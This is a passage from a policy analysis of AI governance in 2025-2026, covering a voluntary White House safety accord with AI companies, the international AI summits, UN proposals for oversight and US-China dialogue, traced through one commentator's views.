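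The design also partly answers Vance and the French commission, because review would apply to frontier companies, which can afford it, and those companies would not write the standards. But it does not specify who would provide the neutral money, which is a large omission. Congress might not vote to provide it, and foundations might not want to pay for a national regulator indefinitely.

### The White House accord

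Washington took a lighter approach. The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety, according to an interview in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, but took it more seriously from the spring of 2026, after Anthropic briefed officials on what its Mythos model could do. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord in which all of the companies' commitments are voluntary. Its terms include independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

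Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Connor Martin, in CFR's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, thought the safeguards, including independent evaluators and oversight by company boards, were sensible. But he saw nothing to compel companies to adopt them while they had more to gain from racing ahead than from avoiding failures.

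Nguyen, Duffy's co-author, was more hopeful. In September, Nguyen had written in CFR's *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments were a start but that real safety would need enforceable standards. After the accord, Nguyen wrote in CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could be effective if the government and others took part. The FINRA idea may survive in some form. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization under the new task force.

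Duffy discussed the task force and the companies on 16 November, at a panel that CFR's event page lists as *AI Safety and Governance* (2026). She appeared with Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology. The page has a recording but no transcript, and no published quotation from the panel shows what Duffy thinks of the accord.

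In her answers to students, which CFR published two days after the signing, she wrote that Americans were "clamoring" for some sort of governance of AI and that the federal government had not yet taken this on. She may have written that before the accord, but if not, it suggests that she did not regard the accord as governance. She directed students to state and local governments instead, because these make many of the decisions about AI in schools, health insurance and policing.

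The accord now has some deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors are better than none, but if each company chooses and pays its own, the arrangement will have the same weakness as the credit ratings that Duffy and her co-authors warned about in July.

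## Whether countries can govern AI together

The White House accord covers only the American companies that signed it. Other countries have AI companies too, and people can misuse a model far from where it was built, so a country can't fully govern AI with its own rules. In October 2023 Duffy named two obstacles to governing AI internationally, and both have grown since.

### Slow governments, many initiatives

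The first obstacle is speed. At the CFR panel before Bletchley Park, Jared Dunnmon described AI systems that could search the whole world for something every day, or answer questions from millions of documents. Duffy asked how governments would deal with that speed and scale, particularly those that "care about a deliberative process" and about building consensus. A government that can issue orders without consulting anyone has less of this problem at home, but all governments face it internationally because a treaty needs the consent of every government that joins.

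In July 2026, a UN scientific panel on AI reported that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged. The UN forum that heard this report will next meet in May 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If that rate holds, agents will by then handle tasks roughly three to six times as large as in July 2026. The evaluator METR's more recent estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, would make them nearly seven times as large.

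The second obstacle is the number of efforts already under way. Duffy told the 2023 audience that Global Partners Digital, a digital policy nonprofit, had recently counted 47 multilateral initiatives on AI governance. She gave the figure from memory, qualified it with "I think," and didn't say what counted as an initiative, so the total may include both serious negotiations and forums that only hold discussions. But Camille François had just listed a British summit, an American executive order, a G7 declaration, expected French announcements and a UN advisory body created the day before. François called it "a little bit of a race." Duffy added China, saying its Belt and Road infrastructure program reached 155 countries.

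The diplomatic calendar is still crowded. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, diplomats could attend a G7 summit, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two other UN-linked gatherings in Geneva, China's World AI Conference and a series of Asia-Pacific digital meetings. A ministry with two people working on AI cannot follow them all.

The two obstacles are connected because getting 193 governments to agree is slow, so smaller groups form to move faster, and the number of initiatives grows. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize, one participant suggested that the UN could act as an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing bodies while others write new frameworks. That would help reduce duplication, but it would not speed up the work of the UN or the smaller groups.

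### China, Europe and the United States

In her February 2024 podcast interview for CFR, Duffy described a "triad" that people were using to think about AI governance. It resembles one that François had borrowed from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who classifies the world's approaches to technology as state-based, rule-based or market-based.

In Duffy's account, China strongly regulated its AI systems, its models and their testing. The European Union had led for years on digital rules that focus on rights and risk, beginning with data privacy, and had just agreed on a draft of its AI Act. Because the EU is a large market, its laws also work to some degree as global governance. A company that wants European customers has to change what it invests in and what it reports, and it may then do the same elsewhere.

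The United States was the third case. Federal money had paid for decades of AI research, but private money had overwhelmingly funded the current generation of systems. Duffy described a real concern that the government had little control over those systems. It had imposed some constraints, including Biden's executive order and export controls on components, but companies otherwise governed the technology themselves.

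This comparison was fair in early 2024 but fits less well now. The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026. The Trump administration says it wants voluntary cooperation, yet it put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Several governments then sought reassurance that they would keep access to American AI. Chinese law now contains some of the same risk categories as the international scientific reports, so China and the West may agree more on what the dangers are than on who should deal with them.

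The European delay matters most for Duffy's argument because, of the three approaches, only Europe's had much effect on companies abroad without their governments' agreement. It can have that effect only when the rules are in force.

### Duffy's remedy: incentives, internet access and standards

Lindsay asked whether the United States could lead on global governance or whether the Europeans and the Chinese would set the rules. Duffy thought the country could play an "incredibly important role" if it stopped treating regulation as the only way to govern AI. Governance, she said, is "all about creating incentives as well as creating constraints."

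Duffy drew her main lesson from the internet. The United States had not done enough to extend access to lower-income countries, which she calls the global majority, and China had "eat[en] our lunch" in Africa. Chinese planners had seen what African governments wanted and provided it at a price they could afford, so Huawei's fiber and hardware now covered the continent. About 30 percent of the world's people still had no internet connection.

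Duffy wanted the United States to listen to those countries' leaders, help them build their own expertise and connect the places that networks had not reached. She also wanted their engineers and scientists to have better access to standards bodies, the committees that set technical specifications. Manufacturers and software developers around the world follow these specifications, so a country that takes no part in setting them has to accept what others chose. A UN treaty and the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of principles and reporting arrangements for AI developers, would "also be important," but she did not want governments to rely on them alone.

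The best evidence for this remedy is that governments are asking for it. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its July dialogue, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments therefore want the safety testing that begins an American offer less than they want training, computing power and internet connections. The need also remains, since 2.2 billion people are still offline.

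But internet access alone won't give a country much say over AI. The UN scientific panel found that the divide comes from being unable to influence how AI develops as well as from lacking access to it. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. A country with good fiber but no computing power has to buy AI services from others. On this evidence, the standards bodies were the stronger half of Duffy's proposal.

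It is also doubtful how much political influence a country gains by supplying infrastructure. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that few of the signatories were African and none were Western. If cheap networks had won China support on AI governance, one would expect to see that support in Africa. African governments may have had other reasons for staying out, and some may still join, but the link between infrastructure and influence, on which Duffy's argument depends, is weaker than it looked in 2024.

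The competition has changed too. Dhanani (2026) writes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, a CSIS analysis, that India and the Gulf states are now offering AI technology to lower-income countries alongside China. This helps the buyers but complicates a plan to restore American leadership. China has done much of its capacity-building by releasing models that anyone can download, which some companies use where American models are too expensive or hard to get. To compete today, the United States would have to match the price and availability of those models as well as Huawei's cables.

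More fundamentally, incentives do not restrain anyone who already has what they need. When a government accepts a fiber network and a seat on a standards committee, neither it nor the companies that build dangerous models promise anything about those models. Duffy's remedy could bring many more countries into AI governance, but they would still need to work out what to agree on.

### Duffy in September 2026

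Duffy spoke again about American leadership at the Johns Hopkins panel on 11 September 2026, two weeks before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The other panelists were Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Miro Plueckebaum of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general.

The moderator, Hendrix, began by reading recent headlines. Anthropic had said that Iran used its model to target US Navy warships, more researchers were warning of extinction, and a senator was pressing OpenAI about a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Hendrix then asked the panelists to set China aside for a moment and say what they would tell Congress to do.

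Duffy, who answered first, joked that she had spent a year refining a set of AI agents to collect the news she needed, and that now even they couldn't keep up. She was applying her 2023 point about speed to her own job.

Duffy's main answer was that the United States, if it was going to lead, would arguably do so best by relying on its strengths. She asked, "what is America best at?" and named openness, due process and accountability, which she wanted Congress to return to, along with support for innovation and the ability to attract talented people from abroad. She also thought Americans should better understand how companies develop AI and what their own taxes pay for.

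In the 2024 podcast, Duffy looked abroad, to African networks and engineers in lower-income countries, whereas in 2026 she started with what Americans know about their own industry. She also complained in 2024 that Congress had failed to pass laws, while her 2026 example, the data center in Memphis, was about officials who had cut short an existing process.

The difference is partly due to the question, since Hendrix had asked about Congress and set China aside. In both years, though, Duffy saw America's appeal to people who want to come and build things as a source of influence. In 2024 she worried that bad court decisions would damage that appeal. In 2026 she added that the United States has to practice openness and accountability at home if it wants to lead by them.

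Duffy has also been wary of treating AI as simply a contest with China. She opened an April 2026 panel called "Tech, Rivalry, and Competing Visions of the Future" by questioning the panel's framing, according to Sinica Podcast's *The China Debate We're Not Having*.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026) on 25 September, after Xi's visit, Duffy said she had hoped for some pleasant surprises and had not had any. The American position at the United Nations that week did surprise her a little. Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had doubled down on their language about AI, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier struck a more open and diplomatic tone on safety. Her colleague Rush Doshi said that the AI dialogue between the United States and China was "thinner than expected."

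### New Delhi and the two blocs

The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was in some respects the meeting Duffy had asked for. It was the first hosted by a global-majority country. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, it drew delegates from more than 100 countries, including over 20 heads of state, and the chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind. The organizers built the program around people, planet and progress, and one of the seven working groups covered human capital. The Carnegie Endowment described a shift in the summits' focus from existential risk at Bletchley Park to AI's real-world effects at New Delhi.

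The closing declaration had 89 signatories, including the United States and China, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests as an explanation that Washington may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation but oppose formal global structures. American officials at the summit promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models that other countries could use to build their own "sovereign" AI.

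The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley Park, but the texts are still not binding, and their focus has moved from safety to adoption. Countries agree more readily to spread a technology than to limit it, so the rising count is weak evidence of whether they can govern AI together. It does show that lower-income countries want to take part when the agenda includes them.

By the summer, China and the United States, the two largest AI powers, were each building their own group. China had its new organization in Shanghai, and the United States had Pax Silica, a nonbinding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after a summit in June, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

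Neither group has much to do with safety so far. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the Chinese body was more about appearances than commitments, and several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. Some feared that the two groups together would make countries see AI governance as a choice between two sides. Duffy's 2024 advice to compete with China's digital projects could have the same effect if lower-income countries saw American help as a reward for siding with Washington.

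### Who would join, and who would check

The most ambitious proposal came on 23 November 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

All 193 UN member states had a seat at the July dialogue in Geneva, and some participants in the Brookings discussion saw it as the first real opportunity for lower-income countries to shape global AI governance. Guterres's plan is the only one of the main proposals that makes independent checking central. But there is no text yet, so nobody knows what countries would be agreeing to, and the United States sent only a senior adviser to Geneva.

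The timetable is optimistic as well. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor would have to finish the job. The Global Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate and could provide the shared evidence. But its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize its work. A vague framework is possible by November 2027, but one with inspectors is very unlikely.

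A smaller group can move faster. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Including companies makes sense because they have the models and would usually be the first to notice when something goes wrong.

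But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" appears to let signatories decide when they need an outside tester. The alerts are the most useful part, because a company can warn others about an incident without first agreeing with them on how much risk is too much. Otherwise, the call has the same weakness as the companies' promises in Seoul.

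The American alternative is voluntary coordination. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing and does not direct officials to test the models during that time. Some testing happens separately, under agreements that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) has with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

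Those agreements may do more for safety than anything governments signed in New Delhi, because they let evaluators examine actual models. They also grew out of the institutes that the first summit launched. But the agreements are voluntary, so companies can withdraw. Other governments, such as Kenya's, have no part in them and have to trust American officials to find problems and report them.

The relationship between the United States and China complicates all three routes. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download. Some people in the industry want China included. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported in May that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had proposed a global governance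 system that could include China.

Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that the Trump-Xi meeting would produce little agreement on AI. The official results were modest. According to China's account of the talks, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, the two countries could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia before leading US-China AI policy in the Biden White House, argued in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that Washington could take steps now to make a later safety deal more likely.

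By November, the US and Chinese governments were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the notice for a Brookings event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Such a channel doesn't limit anyone's models or involve inspectors, but it needs only two governments to agree, and their countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. It would leave out nearly every government that went to New Delhi, including the ones Duffy most wanted the United States to listen to.
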